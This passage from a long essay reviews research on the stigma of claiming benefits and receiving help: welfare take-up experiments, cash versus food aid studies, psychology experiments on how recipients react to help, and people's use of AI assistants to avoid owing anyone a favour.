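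His doubt still applies to the letters in the drawer, because it is odd to say that letters send a message if nobody will ever read them. But the state is acting on the belief that some of its citizens are inferior. Someone can object to that without a theory of meaning, and this objection is probably the best way to state Anderson's case.

People can disagree about the best interpretation of a policy, and Anderson finds pity in policies where Knight finds justice. One way to choose between them is to ask which reason better explains the detailed rules. Britain's Blind Person's Allowance lets blind people earn more before they pay income tax. It is open to cheerful and miserable people alike, and nobody has to say that they would rather see. The extra costs of blindness explain those rules quite well, while compensation for a wretched life would be a poor explanation. Van Parijs's test is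 difficult to explain without ranking people, because the ranking decides who gets the money.

The covering letter matters less on this approach. A government that reworded its letters but kept the same rules, as researchers have tried in field experiments, might make claimants feel better without answering Anderson's objection.

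## Benefit letters and cash aid: field experiments on stigma

Most real benefits, unlike the cheques Anderson's imaginary Board sends unasked, go only to people who apply, and many entitled people never do. Economists call the share of entitled people who claim a benefit its take-up. Bhargava and Manoli (2015), in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, cite estimates of take-up in the United States in 2004 and 2005 of about 75 per cent for a tax credit for low-paid workers, 55 per cent for food stamps and 42 per cent for cash welfare.

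If people mind being shamed or looked down on, some should be willing to give up money to avoid it. Low take-up of benefits could be a sign of this, but it could also mean that people haven't heard of the benefits, and a benefits office can't easily tell shame from lack of awareness.

### Moffitt's fixed cost

The American economist Robert Moffitt gave the idea a mathematical form in *An Economic Model of Welfare Stigma* (1983). Economists usually assume that people prefer more income to less, so they found it puzzling that anyone would turn down a benefit. Moffitt supposed that being on welfare carries a cost of its own, whatever the size of the payment. Leaving out his treatment of working hours, a person claims only if

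U(Y + B) − φ > U(Y)

Here Y is her income without the benefit, B is the benefit, U is the satisfaction she gets from a given income, and φ (phi) is the fixed amount of satisfaction she loses to stigma. For her to claim the benefit, the extra satisfaction from the money has to be greater than φ.

Suppose U is the natural logarithm of weekly income, a common choice because it makes each extra dollar matter less to people who have more. Let φ be 0.25. A woman with $200 a week who could claim $50 would gain ln(250) − ln(200), or about 0.22, which is less than φ, so she doesn't apply. She would apply if the benefit were more than about $57. A woman with $100 a week would gain about 0.41 from the same $50, so she does apply.

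Moffitt also tested whether stigma grows with the payment, which would make a dollar of welfare worth less than a dollar of wages. He found little evidence of this in data on American women who headed households. The data instead supported a fixed stigma from being on welfare, whatever the size of the payment.

Some economists have seen stigma as useful because it can deter the better-off woman from claiming while the poorer one still claims. Ernest Brown had defended the household means test in a similar way. But the poorer woman suffers the stigma too, even though she would count as a success in take-up figures. After subtracting φ, she is only as well off as if she had $117 a week and no stigma, so a benefit that costs the taxpayer $50 is worth about $17 to her.

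The screening also depends on everyone having the same φ. A widow who grew up believing that only failures take relief might have a φ of 0.5, and she would refuse the $50 even if she were living on $100 a week.

Measuring φ is difficult because applying brings other burdens, such as filling in forms and finding documents. If c stands for those burdens, a woman claims only if her gain is greater than φ + c, so a researcher who sees only that she didn't claim can't tell which of the two put her off. In *Stigma in Welfare Programs* (2025), Pablo Celhay and colleagues note that researchers since Moffitt have mostly explained what they could of low take-up and attributed the rest to stigma.

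Celhay and colleagues instead linked survey answers to accurate records to find people who received a benefit but didn't report it. Recipients were less likely to leave out their benefits if more of the people around them also received them. Some omissions must be mistakes, but mistakes alone wouldn't follow this pattern, so many recipients seem to care what others think of them. These recipients had all claimed, though, so the method doesn't show how many people stigma kept from claiming.

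An experiment can get closer to an answer by changing only the part of a letter that might affect φ and counting the claims.

### Letters about a tax credit

The Earned Income Tax Credit tops up the earnings of low-paid Americans through the tax system. Bhargava and Manoli persuaded the federal tax agency, the IRS, to test different letters about it. In November 2010 the IRS wrote to 35,050 people in California who had filed a 2009 tax return and seemed entitled to the credit but hadn't claimed it, even after one reminder. A typical recipient could expect over $500. To get the money, they had to sign a short form and post it back in a stamped envelope.

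The IRS randomly chose which version each person received. The standard version was a brief, readable notice with a short form, and 23 per cent of people who got it claimed. The table shows how much each change to the standard version raised or lowered that share.

| Change to the standard letter | Effect on claims |
|---|---|
| Naming the most the person could receive | +8 points |
| Promising no penalty for honest mistakes | no clear effect |
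| Printing "good news" on the envelope | no clear effect |
| Crediting the refund to the person's hard work | no clear effect |
| Stating that four in five people claim | −4 points |
| Adding a page of information about the credit | −4 points |
| Using a longer form | −4 points |
| Using the older, denser notice | −6 points |

Of the people who got both the dense notice and the longer form, only 14 per cent claimed. They had ignored nearly the same letter a few months earlier, so a second reminder was enough for those who claimed.

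Bhargava and Manoli designed two of the changes to reduce stigma. The first told people that "You may have earned a refund due to your many hours of employment", so that the money would seem like a reward rather than welfare. The share who claimed fell by 0.7 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Only 1,844 people received the letter, so the experiment could have missed a gain of about one point, but the result rules out a gain of eight points.

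The other change was to tell them that four out of five people usually claim their refund, so that claiming would seem normal. This made them less likely to claim, and Bhargava and Manoli can only guess why. In an online survey, people who read this version thought an audit was somewhat more likely, so it may have made recipients nervous.

The results also fit badly with the idea that people weighed the money against a fixed burden of claiming it. Those who could expect $4,000 or more claimed less often (14 per cent) than those who could expect under $500 (24 per cent). These were different kinds of people, and anyone who had already missed $4,000 twice may have been hard to reach. But when the IRS randomly varied the maximum benefit in the headline for people with children, a maximum of $3,043 raised claims by 13 percentage points, while maximums above $5,000 raised them by only 4 to 6.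 Perhaps people thought they would already have heard about such a large sum if it were really theirs.

Bhargava and Manoli conclude that confusion and complexity, not stigma, kept people from claiming. They add that this credit was unlikely to carry much stigma, because people apply by post and nobody sees them. In their online survey, average agreement with "I respect anyone who decides to claim the earned income credit" was 77 out of 100, and fewer than 4 per cent of people disagreed.

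That question may have missed any shame people felt about receiving help themselves. The father who was ashamed of the plain box of groceries might respect every other family that got one. A better question would have asked people how they would feel about claiming the credit themselves.

### Letters about the rent

Jessica Lasky-Fink and Elizabeth Linos, of the Harvard Kennedy School, found a different result in *Improving Delivery of the Social Safety Net* (2024). In two field experiments on rental assistance, some tenants got a letter that only gave information about the programme, while others got one that also tried to remove the shame of applying. The second kind of letter told tenants roughly what the paper's earlier title said, *It's Not Your Fault*.

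Kassirer, Jami and Kouchaki (2024), in *Is In-kind Kinder than Cash?*, describe the result as a relative increase of about 40 per cent in applications. If five tenants in a hundred would have applied after the ordinary letter, seven would have applied after the kinder one. In the tax credit experiment, a 40 per cent increase would have meant nine more claims for every hundred letters, but the letter about hard work produced no additional claims.

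The IRS letter praised people who had jobs and probably didn't think of the credit as charity, so the letter may have had little shame to remove. But tenants who are behind on rent have failed to pay a bill that most people think a responsible adult should pay, and a letter that says they aren't to blame responds to what they may think of themselves. The IRS had also written only to people who had ignored the credit twice, so few of them were probably close to applying.

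Lasky-Fink, Linos and Wallace (2026), in *Stigma and the Social Safety Net*, provide some support for this explanation. They ran four surveys of 11,164 Americans in all. In one, each person read about a single programme and answered questions about four kinds of stigma:

1. societal stigma, or thinking badly of people who receive the benefit
2. internalised stigma, or expecting to be ashamed of receiving it oneself
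3. expecting other people to look down on recipients
4. expecting officials to treat applicants badly

Rental assistance and cash welfare for families carried the most stigma overall. People expected worse treatment and more contempt from others for receiving these than for receiving the tax credit. All the means-tested programmes carried more stigma than Social Security, the state pension.

People generally expected to feel worse about receiving a benefit themselves than they felt about others who received it, which suggests that Bhargava and Manoli's question about respect was the wrong one. Internalised stigma was also the best predictor of whether people said they would apply. Among people on low incomes, those whose internalised stigma was one standard deviation higher were about 19 percentage points less likely to say they would apply, compared with 12 points for societal stigma. One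 standard deviation is roughly the gap between someone in the middle and someone more ashamed than five out of six people.

These answers are hypothetical, and 59 per cent said they would apply for cash welfare, although far fewer eligible families do. The survey also can't show that shame caused the reluctance, since a woman who already opposes welfare may say both that she would be ashamed of it and that she wouldn't apply. The mailings to tenants are better evidence of cause because the researchers changed the message and measured what people did.

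Telling a tenant that her arrears are not her fault implies that she might have reason to be ashamed if they were, and application counts don't measure this harm. Wolff and Anderson objected to a state that sorts the unlucky from the careless, and this letter comforts the tenant by counting her among the unlucky. A man who lost his rent money at the races would get no comfort from it, though he may need the help as much.

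### One payment with three explanations

These letters were all meant to get people to apply. Thomas, Otis and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a science of delivering aid with dignity*, instead gave money to all 565 participants and studied how the accompanying message affected them. The participants lived in Kibera and Kawangware, two large informal settlements in Nairobi. Each received 400 Kenyan shillings, about two days' wages, through a mobile phone account.

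They also heard one of three messages, chosen at random, about the organisation that was paying. *More Than Money* (Abraham, 2017), the public registration of the experiment, gives the wording. The Poverty Alleviation Organization wanted to "reduce financial hardship among the poor" and help people like the listener make ends meet. The Individual Empowerment Organization trusted people to know how to become independent and suggested starting a business or training for a job. The Community Empowerment Organization gave money so that people could help those they cared about, for instance by creating jobs or teaching children.

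Participants then answered questions about stigma and about confidence in their own abilities, and picked two short videos to watch from a list of six. Two of the videos taught business skills, and the others included comedy and football highlights.

People who heard either empowerment message were more confident, and more hopeful of rising in society, than those who heard the poverty message. Only the community message reduced felt stigma and made people significantly more likely to pick a business video. Stanford News' *'Poverty alleviation' and 'needy?'* (2020) quotes Thomas as saying that people in these crowded settlements can do well "only if the people around you also do well". An offer to make them independent may have appealed to them less than it would to an American charity's staff.

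The choice of video was real, since people spent their own time watching, but it was small and made minutes after they heard the message. Some may have picked videos they thought the organisation would approve of. The business ideas in the community message can't fully explain its effect, because the individual message also mentioned business and had no significant effect on which videos people chose.

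The experiment also had no group that received the money with a neutral message or no message. The community message did better than the poverty message, but without such a group we can't tell whether the poverty message harmed people or the community message helped them. Accounts of the study tend to assume that the poverty message did harm. *Beyond “The Poor”* (2024), a FinDev Gateway blog post by members of the research team, argues that calling people "the poor" can disempower them, and reports that 97 per cent of the 30 largest cash programmes in Africa have mission statements that stress what recipients lack.

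Charities have a reason to describe people this way if it brings in donations. Thomas and colleagues tested this in an online survey of about 1,400 potential American donors, who read the same descriptions. The wording made no difference to how much they were willing to give. This result may not hold for real appeals, which have to attract the attention of people who weren't planning to read them, whereas survey participants are paid to read. But it does weaken the excuse that charities need to humble recipients to raise money for them.

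Charities can't easily know in advance which wording will suit a particular place. The researchers asked small groups of recipients to predict which message would best motivate people in their community to build skills. The recipients' predictions ranked the messages more accurately than small pilot experiments or surveys of how much people liked each message. The method is cheap, and it treats recipients as people who know something the charity doesn't.

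Small courtesies may do less than a change in the stated purpose of the aid. *A dignity framework for respectful development* reports three experiments in Kenya and the United States. Minor acts of respect by a charity didn't improve Kenyan recipients' confidence or well-being, and American donors were unwilling to pay extra for efforts to protect recipients' dignity. Thomas and colleagues' new wording cost nothing, so it didn't require donors to pay more.

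### Money or groceries

The family might prefer the neighbour's parcels to two £20 notes left at their back door every week, even though the cash would give them more choice. Samantha Kassirer, Ata Jami and Maryam Kouchaki tested this preference in five experiments with 3,110 people who had trouble affording food.

The first was a field experiment with 500 people in Kibera. The researchers told half of them that they could collect cooking oil, sugar and maize flour that weekend, and told the other half that they could collect money to help buy such food. Each offer was worth 600 shillings, about $5, and neither group learned of the other's offer. People offered money were less likely to collect it than people offered food.

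People were making a real decision about real aid, but shame isn't the only possible explanation. The researchers didn't tell them beforehand how much the aid was worth. Someone told about oil, sugar and flour has some idea of what she will get, while someone told about money to help buy food might imagine 50 shillings and decide it isn't worth the walk. She might also wonder what a stranger handing out cash wants from her.

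Kassirer and colleagues ran the other four experiments online in the United States, asking people with too little money for food to imagine that a charity had offered them money or food. Participants again said they would be less willing to accept money than food. They also expected to feel more ashamed and less cared for if they took the money.

Kassirer and colleagues base their explanation on the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory of social relationships. In communal sharing, people give according to need, as a family does at dinner. In market pricing, people expect to get something of proportionate value in return. Money belongs mainly to market pricing, so a person who takes cash from a charity feels that she is getting something for nothing, whereas food is something people share.

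This would explain why help given as money creates a stronger sense of indebtedness, though the evidence that people think of money and in-kind help in these terms is weak. In a preliminary test, participants rated their relationship with a charity from 1 (only communal sharing) to 7 (only market pricing). The average rating was 2.54 among those offered groceries and 2.84 among those offered money, so both groups saw the relationship as mostly sharing.

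In the fifth experiment, the gap between money and food disappeared when the giver was the government, and people were about equally willing to accept either. Kassirer and colleagues tested this only with imagined offers, so it may not hold at a real benefits office. Equal willingness also doesn't rule out shame, since people may have been equally ashamed of accepting either.

A likely reason is that people feel entitled to state help and so don't need to think about what they can give back. Ekeland (2021), in *COVID‐19's ambiguous parcel*, describes a supporting case from a small rural township during the South African lockdown. The government failed to provide the relief it had promised, so a local group gave out food parcels in imitation of a government scheme. The parcels caused dissatisfaction and tension. Residents risked public humiliation if they became indebted to their neighbours,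 but depending on the government didn't always worry them in the same way.

IDinsight's *The Dignity Report* (2022), by contrast, holds that cash is more respectful than aid in kind because recipients decide for themselves what they need. People may feel respected by the freedom to choose and still be ashamed to collect the money. Lasky-Fink and colleagues found a small difference in the same direction as Kassirer's. In their experiment, 4,000 Americans compared pairs of hypothetical government programmes and were 1.9 percentage points less likely to say they would be ashamed of a programme that gave goods than of one that gave unrestricted cash.

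### What a better letter can do

Bhargava and Manoli's tax credit experiment allows the fairest comparison between wording and paperwork because it tested both on the same people. A shorter notice, a shorter form and a clear statement of the sum available raised claims far more than any attempt to reassure people about stigma. Among recipients with children, the simpler notice raised the claim rate by 8.4 percentage points for those with below-average incomes and by 3.6 points for those with above-average incomes. That counts against the idea that forms usefully discourage the people who need the money least.

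Bhargava and Manoli estimate that sending their best letters to every tax filer who had missed the credit would only cut the share of eligible people who don't receive it from 25 to 22 per cent. Most of the rest don't file a tax return, so the IRS doesn't know to write to them.

These results concern a benefit that carries little stigma. Where people are more ashamed, as with rent assistance, a sentence about blame seems able to persuade many people who were already thinking of applying. If the sentence is true, leaving it out would be hard to justify, since including it doesn't raise the cost of postage.

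None of the field experiments varied who could see the claimant. The IRS used the post, Thomas and colleagues used mobile phones, and the people in Kibera collected food and money in the same way. The experiments therefore don't test the effect of claiming in public, as in the market-day queue outside the town hall, although recipients who hide their benefits from survey interviewers would presumably dislike it.

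If Moffitt is right that stigma is the same whatever the size of the benefit, the amount should matter, because a large enough payment would outweigh the stigma. In the tax credit experiment, people's doubts about whether they qualified mattered more than the amount. That isn't much evidence against Moffitt, because people who don't think they qualify have no payment to weigh against the stigma.

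Who qualifies for a programme may matter more for stigma than how the letter describes them. Receiving aid meant only for the very poorest shows that a person is very poor, however the letter is worded. When people compared Lasky-Fink and colleagues' invented programmes, they were about 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to pick out a programme as stigmatised if it was limited to families of three with incomes of $10,000 a year or less than if the limit was $58,000. Replacing cash with goods had a smaller effect.

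Stigma may also be one reason why the forms are long. In the same surveys, people who thought worse of claimants were more willing to make them meet work requirements and produce documents. Conservatives said they would be less ashamed to use a programme with strict requirements, while liberals said they would be more ashamed. A conservative claimant can feel reassured that she has proved herself by completing a strict form, while a liberal can feel insulted by it, so an office that serves both can't choose a form that spares everyone.

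Governments can sometimes pay benefits without requiring a form. In 1990, if a tax return suggested that someone had missed the Earned Income Tax Credit, the IRS sent them the money. An estimated 80 to 86 per cent of eligible people received the credit then, compared with 75 per cent in 2005. The comparison favours the older system, because in 1990 only people with children could get the credit, and they still claim it more often than others. But people who get an unexpected cheque don't have to ask for help or describe themselves as needing it.

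## Helping experiments: when assistance lowers self-esteem

People often react badly when someone helps them without being asked. Psychologists have studied this for about fifty years by helping people with puzzles, exam questions and office work, then asking them how they feel. Many use questionnaires to measure self-threat, the experience of having one's competence or worth called into question. They also ask about mood and the recipient's opinion of the helper.

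Most of the questionnaires ask whether people feel secure or successful at that moment. In Darwall's terms, these feelings are closer to appraisal respect than to recognition respect, so a low score doesn't show that someone has lost her self-respect.

### Support and threat in the same act

Jeffrey Fisher, Arie Nadler and Sheryle Whitcher-Alagna set out their threat-to-self-esteem model in *Recipient Reactions to Aid* (1982) to explain why people are sometimes grateful for help and sometimes resent it.

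1. Help usually supports the recipient, because it deals with a problem and shows that somebody cares.
2. The same help can threaten her, because it implies that she is inferior to the helper or dependent on him.
3. The helper, the task and the recipient's own view of herself determine which of these is stronger.
4. If the support is stronger, she feels better, likes the helper and is willing to accept more help.
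5. If the threat is stronger, she feels worse, thinks less of the helper and tries to manage alone.

An accountant may be glad when a colleague changes her tyre but annoyed when he corrects her spreadsheet, because she takes pride in her spreadsheets. She may also mind the correction more than a trainee would, since she has a higher opinion of her skill to protect. Shell and Eisenberg (1992), in *A developmental model of recipients' reactions to aid*, called this account of reactions to help the dominant framework in the field.

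The model can explain almost any result after the fact, because a researcher can always say that an upset recipient felt more threat than support. It is testable only when researchers predict which feature of the help will increase the threat and then vary that feature alone.

Fisher and Nadler's *The Effect of Similarity Between Donor and Recipient* (1974) reports an experiment that varied whether participants received aid and whether the potential donor was similar to them. Aid from a similar person lowered participants' self-esteem and self-confidence, while aid from a dissimilar person raised their self-esteem. People presumably compare themselves with others like them, so help from such a person shows them that they have fallen behind. Hobbes made much the same claim about benefits from equals.

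*Effect of donor resources on recipient self-esteem and self-help* describes an experiment that varied how much the donor had. People who received aid from a donor with plenty thought less well of themselves than people whose well-supplied donor gave them nothing. They also tended to do more to help themselves. A threat to self-esteem can therefore make people work harder, although the extra effort here was only a tendency.

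### Help that people can't return

Martin Greenberg and Solomon Shapiro tested the effect of debt in *Indebtedness* (1971). Participants worked alongside a partner on a task they could not do well without help. Some expected to have a chance to help the partner later, and others did not. Those who did not expect to return the help asked for less of it.

The family had the same difficulty with their neighbour, though in the laboratory the debt was trivial and the partner was a stranger. Questionnaires given to recipients would miss this harm, because people who avoid a debt by not asking for help never become recipients.

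The evidence that people feel bound to return help is weaker than Mauss's readers might expect. In a 2006 experiment, Monica Bartlett and David DeSteno found that people who had received help were more willing to help in return, and attributed this to gratitude. *Gratitude, indebtedness, and reciprocity* describes an attempt to repeat the first of their studies with an added measure of indebtedness. In the repeat study, receiving help did not make people more likely to return it, and neither gratitude nor indebtedness was associated with whether they did.

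One failed replication doesn't show that the original effect was false. Ma, Tunney and Ferguson (2017) pooled 91 studies and found that more grateful people tend to be more helpful, with a correlation of about 0.37. But their meta-analysis is about gratitude and provides little evidence on whether debt makes recipients feel worse. The replication also doesn't contradict Greenberg and Shapiro's finding that people avoided a debt, because a person who doesn't intend to repay a stranger may still dislike owing him something.

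### Help that nobody asked for

Psychologists call help assumptive when the helper gives it unasked and without evidence that this particular person needs it. In *Social Stigma and the Potential Costs of Assumptive Help*, Schneider and colleagues (1996) had a white peer give such help to some Black and white students but not to others. They predicted that the help would lower Black students' self-esteem and mood, and would harm them more than it harmed white students. The results matched this prediction on a measure of how competent the students felt.

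Even if the helper acted the same way towards both groups, the help could have conveyed something different to each. A white student could see the help as friendliness, while a Black student had reason to wonder whether the helper had assumed she would struggle because she was Black, and she could not easily ask him.

Information about ability can remove this kind of doubt. Nadler describes experiments by Madeline Heilman and colleagues in which some women were told they had been made leaders because of their sex. These women rated their own leadership lower than women who believed they had been chosen on merit, and then picked a less demanding task. Women who were also told they were well qualified did not pick the easier task. Men's ratings did not suffer when they were chosen for their sex, perhaps because they had been given no reason to doubt that men could lead.

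At work, unrequested help can also harm the person who gives it. Harari, Parke and Marr (2022), in *When Helping Hurts Helpers*, compared help that people requested with help that colleagues offered or gave unasked. In four studies and a supplementary one, which combined experiments with workplace research, unrequested help caused more self-threat, especially when the helper had higher status. Recipients were less likely to accept it, and they thought less of the helper's performance and of their relationship with the helper.

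The University of Maryland's *When Helping Hurts the Helper* calls this the first study to compare how requested and offered help affect the helper. But in 1974 Broll, Gross and Piliavin compared how much recipients liked the helper in each case, and they found the opposite. People liked a helper less when they had asked for help than when the helper had offered it. Their explanation was that asking amounts to admitting a lack of ability.

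Both explanations are plausible. Someone who asks for help has to say that she can't cope, like Wolff's claimant at the benefits office, while someone who is offered it learns that others have already noticed. An office worker may mind the offer more because her colleagues' opinion of her affects her chances of promotion, whereas a student in a laboratory will never see the helper again. Harari and colleagues have the stronger evidence about workplaces, since some of it was collected there.

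They consider it impractical and potentially harmful for colleagues to wait for a request before helping. People often don't realise that they need help, as Marr says on the website of the university's business school, Maryland Smith (2021). A junior nurse who has misread a dose will not ask anyone to check it. Harari and colleagues suggest that helpers signal a more balanced exchange. A senior colleague who offers to read someone's draft, for example, might ask for comments on her own. Maryland Smith also advises employees to remember that helping them is part of a manager's job. They can then see a manager's correction as something the firm owes them rather than as a favour.

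### Helping as a way to keep rank

Help from a similar person hurt in 1974, while in 1996 the help that hurt came from someone of another race. These results can be reconciled if people mind help most when it comes from someone they think they are, or ought to be, equal to. A white classmate differs from a Black student in race, but he is also a fellow student to whom she has no reason to feel inferior.

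In *Inter-Group Helping Relations as Power Relations*, Nadler (2002) draws on this idea to explain how groups use help to keep or challenge their rank. He accepts that members of a dominant group can be kind, but thinks they may also give help because it confirms that the other group depends on them. In that case, they will prefer help that solves the problem without making the recipients better able to solve the next one.

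The lower-status group's response depends on what its members think of the hierarchy. If they regard it as fair and settled, they can accept a ready-made solution with little harm, because depending on others fits their view of themselves. Margalit's grateful labourer is in this position. If they regard it as unfair and open to change, accepting would mean conceding the inferior status they dispute, so they refuse or take only help that equips them to manage alone.

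Nadler's evidence about the helpers' motives is thin. He cites a study in which Canadians opposed empowering help for immigrants whom they saw as economic competitors, but people can fear for their jobs without caring about rank. He has better evidence that onlookers judge a request for help by who makes it. Students in Tel Aviv watched a video of a 12-year-old girl who had failed a course. Some heard that her father was a lawyer and others that he was a school janitor. When the girl asked for help, students rated her chances in the course at 4.6 if she was the lawyer's daughter and 3.4 if she was the janitor's. When help wasn't mentioned, the ratings were 4.2 and 4.0.

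Asking for help seems to have made the richer girl look sensible and the poorer one look weak. Each group had only ten students, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. If the pattern is real, though, telling poor children that there is no shame in asking is incomplete advice, because others may think less of them for it.

Nadler also reports an experiment by Samer Halabi with 164 Arab students at Israeli high schools. They took what they believed was an official knowledge test, run by a man who introduced himself as either Arab or Jewish. He gave some of them the answers to the hardest questions without being asked. Students helped by the Jewish examiner rated their self-worth at 5.2 on average, against 6.0 for those he did not help. Help from the Arab examiner did not have this effect. In another experiment, 48 Arab women asked an Arab helper for help about twice as often as a Jewish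 one. The 48 Jewish women asked Arab and Jewish helpers about equally often, although Nadler had expected them to avoid asking the Arab helper.

Neither experiment measured whether the students thought the hierarchy could change, which is central to the account. Nadler and Halabi tested this directly in *Intergroup Helping as Status Relations* (2006), which opens with Mauss on the potlatch.

In the first of their four experiments, 67 Israeli undergraduates took a test that supposedly sorted people by how they perceived things. All were told that they belonged to the group with the weaker thinking skills. Half heard that this result rarely changed, and half that it might change from one test to the next. They then tried to solve some anagrams, most of them nearly impossible, and were told that a partner from the stronger group had done better. Some received a note from the partner with four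 solutions and the words "It seems that you're having some difficulty—let me help."

Among students who thought their group's status might change, the average mood was 3.20 out of 7 for those who got the note and 4.10 for those who did not. Among students who thought it was fixed, the averages were 4.58 and 4.80. So the note seemed to lower mood by about 0.9 points when status could change and by only 0.2 when it couldn't. Thirteen students chose to write back. Of those who had received help, the six with fixed status sent thanks or hopes of working together, while the three with changeable status all wrote some version of "Thanks, but I can handle it myself".

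Nadler and Halabi call the difference between these two effects significant. But by their figures, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large is about 5.6 per cent, just above the usual limit of 5 per cent. Small experiments that find an effect also tend to overestimate it, and this one had only about 17 students in each group, so 0.9 points is probably too high.

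In the second experiment, which used real groups, 71 Arab-Israeli pupils aged 16 and 17 read either that the gap in test scores between Arab and Jewish students had stayed the same or that it was narrowing. An Arab or Jewish examiner then quietly pointed out the answers to four hard questions. Pupils who had read that the gap was narrowing and got help from the Jewish examiner were in the worst mood, at 4.26 out of 7, compared with 5.2 to 5.6 in the other three groups. They also rated Jews in general lower, at 2.75 out of 7, against 4.3 or more in the other groups.

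The result for mood is again borderline, though the one for ratings of Jews is clearer. The experiment also lacked a group of pupils who received no help, so the Jewish examiner's presence alone might have lowered the pupils' mood. Halabi's earlier experiment makes that less likely, because its students with a Jewish examiner felt worse only if he helped them. All these studies took place in Israel, where relations between Arabs and Jews are unusually tense, and Nadler himself doubts that their results would hold everywhere.

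If the pattern holds, news of progress toward equality can make help harder to accept. People who used to thank a dominant group for its help may start to object, and the group may see this as ingratitude. The recipients may have stopped believing that they belong below their helpers. This fits the potlatch, where an unreturned gift did the most damage between rivals.

### Answers and hints

Nadler distinguishes dependency-oriented help, which gives the recipient a complete solution, from autonomy-oriented help, which gives the recipient the means to find one. For example, giving someone the answer to a division problem is dependency-oriented, while showing them how to do long division is autonomy-oriented. The same helper can offer either kind, but they imply different things about what the recipient can do.

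In Nadler and Halabi's fourth experiment, 56 pupils at a high school in a midsize Israeli town learned that a prestigious school in Haifa was also taking part. Half heard that the gap between the schools was steady, and half that it was narrowing. Half of each group read an article praising their own school, to strengthen their attachment to it, and the rest read one about the environment. Each pupil then faced three unsolvable arithmetic problems. For each problem, they could refuse help or ask a pupil at the Haifa school for either the answer or a hint.

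The table shows how many of the three problems the average pupil dealt with in each way. The figures for hints are three minus the other two figures.

| What pupils read | No help | Answer | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, gap steady | 0.67 | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Environment, gap narrowing | 0.50 | 1.43 | 1.07 |
| Praise of their school, gap steady | 0.36 | 1.21 | 1.43 |
| Praise of their school, gap narrowing | 1.31 | 0.00 | 1.69 |

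None of the pupils who felt attached to their school and thought it was catching up asked for an answer. They refused help on more problems than anyone else, but they still asked the rival school for hints on more than half of the problems. They seem to have objected to being given the answer, not to getting help from Haifa.

That group probably contained only about 14 pupils, so the zero is weaker evidence than it seems. The pupils also had little to lose by their choice, since nothing important depended on the sums. A man whose boiler fails in January wants it mended, and he is unlikely to feel belittled if an engineer does it without teaching him how. Hints can be condescending too, for example when a teacher withholds an answer and makes a pupil guess. People seem to prefer hints most when they want to be good at the task, which is also when the threat-to-self-esteem model predicts that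 help will hurt most.

### Help that goes unnoticed

The recipients in these experiments knew that they were getting help. Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000), in *Invisible support and adjustment to stress*, studied support that recipients don't know they are getting. They suspected that being aware of support causes distress, which would explain why people who received support often seemed no better off.

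In one study, couples kept daily diaries of the support they gave and received while one partner, a law graduate, prepared for the New York State bar examination. The supporters reported many acts of support that the examinees did not, and this unnoticed support helped the examinees cope with the stress. But examinees who did notice emotional support tended to be more anxious and depressed, as *Social Support in Context of Bar Exam Preparation* (2009) recounts.

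The diaries can't show that noticing support caused the distress. A partner is more likely to offer comfort on a day when the examinee is visibly distressed, and the examinee is more likely to remember it. The sample was also small. *The costs and benefits of practical and emotional support on adjustment* (Shrout, Herman and Bolger, 2006) used diaries from 68 couples and found that practical support, as reported by the partner, was beneficial. The research group later collected diaries from 312 graduates and their partners. *The Effects of Daily Support Transactions During Acute Stress* (Shrout, Bolger and colleagues), which describes that work, still treats unnoticed support as the exception to a pattern in which receiving support goes with worse mood.

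Experiments provide better evidence of cause. Niall Bolger and David Amarel (2007) told women students that they would have to give a speech, and arranged for another student, secretly working for the researchers, to offer support. When the support was "invisible", she might direct her advice at the experimenter, so that the participant could benefit without seeming to need it. Invisible support reduced the women's distress, while open support had no effect or increased it. Bolger and Amarel concluded that support worked when it avoided suggesting that the recipient couldn't cope.

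### If the harm depends on noticing

Taken at face value, these results support giving in secret, as Arcesilaus did with his hidden purse. They even suggest that the recipient should never discover the help, whereas Arcesilaus's friend found the purse. A husband following this approach would take the phone off the hook and do the shopping without mentioning either.

This would prevent shame, indebtedness and self-threat, which occur only if a person feels them, but not humiliation in Margalit's sense, which can occur without being felt. A person also can't refuse help she doesn't notice. If the husband quietly turns away a friend whose company his wife would have enjoyed, she can't tell him to stop.

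Concealment may also mislead the recipient about herself. The wife who passes the examination may believe she can work fourteen hours a day without support. That belief is pleasant and may even help her through the last week, but she could regret it if it leads her to take a demanding job in another city.

People also benefit from believing that support is available, though particular acts of support often don't help them. *Social Support in Context of Bar Exam Preparation* describes this as a long-standing puzzle in the research. A wife who never noticed any help from her husband would have little reason to believe she could count on him. So a couple who hid all their help from each other might lose the more reliable benefit to avoid a less certain harm.

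Bolger and Amarel's explanation suggests a less drastic remedy. If open support hurts because it implies that the recipient can't cope, the helper can avoid that implication without hiding the help. A husband who says "you're not managing, let me cook" tells his wife that she can't cope. If it is his turn and he says so instead, he makes no such judgement, and she can still see that he is helping and tell him that she would rather cook.

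## Present AI assistants: help without an onlooker or a creditor

A man who can't understand a letter from his landlord could ask his sister or an adviser at the town hall, but either would learn that he was stuck, and his sister might expect him to look after her cat in return. If he pasted the letter into an AI assistant such as ChatGPT instead, nobody he knows would find out and he wouldn't owe anyone a favour.

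Much of the harm described so far needs a second person, such as a neighbour who sees the queue or a friend who gave up a kidney. Many users of AI assistants describe relief at getting help without such a person. But experiments suggest that AI help can still make people feel less competent, and other people may look down on them for using it.

### Asking without embarrassment

Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked an AI for advice about dealing with friends, partners or relatives. Jimmy, a car technician, said that asking other people for help makes him feel "embarrassed, like I owe them a favor", but that asking AI does not. Leon liked being able to repeat a question without anyone becoming impatient. The researchers recruited people who already used AI this way, so they were unlikely to meet anyone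 who found it more embarrassing than asking a friend. Many of the 26 said they turned to AI only after running out of other options.

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. Sixty-two per cent said they had turned to AI because they didn't want to burden or worry someone, twice as many as said they couldn't afford professional help. Only 40 per cent said they had nobody they trusted, which means many were sparing people they could have talked to. One respondent expected to have to be useful to other people in return for their emotional support.

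Greenberg and Shapiro's participants could avoid a debt only by asking for less help, but someone like this respondent can get an answer from a chatbot without owing anyone. Worrying a friend isn't quite the same as owing her, however. Someone who calls a friend at two in the morning, in tears, may feel bad about her lost sleep even if he has taken such calls from her.

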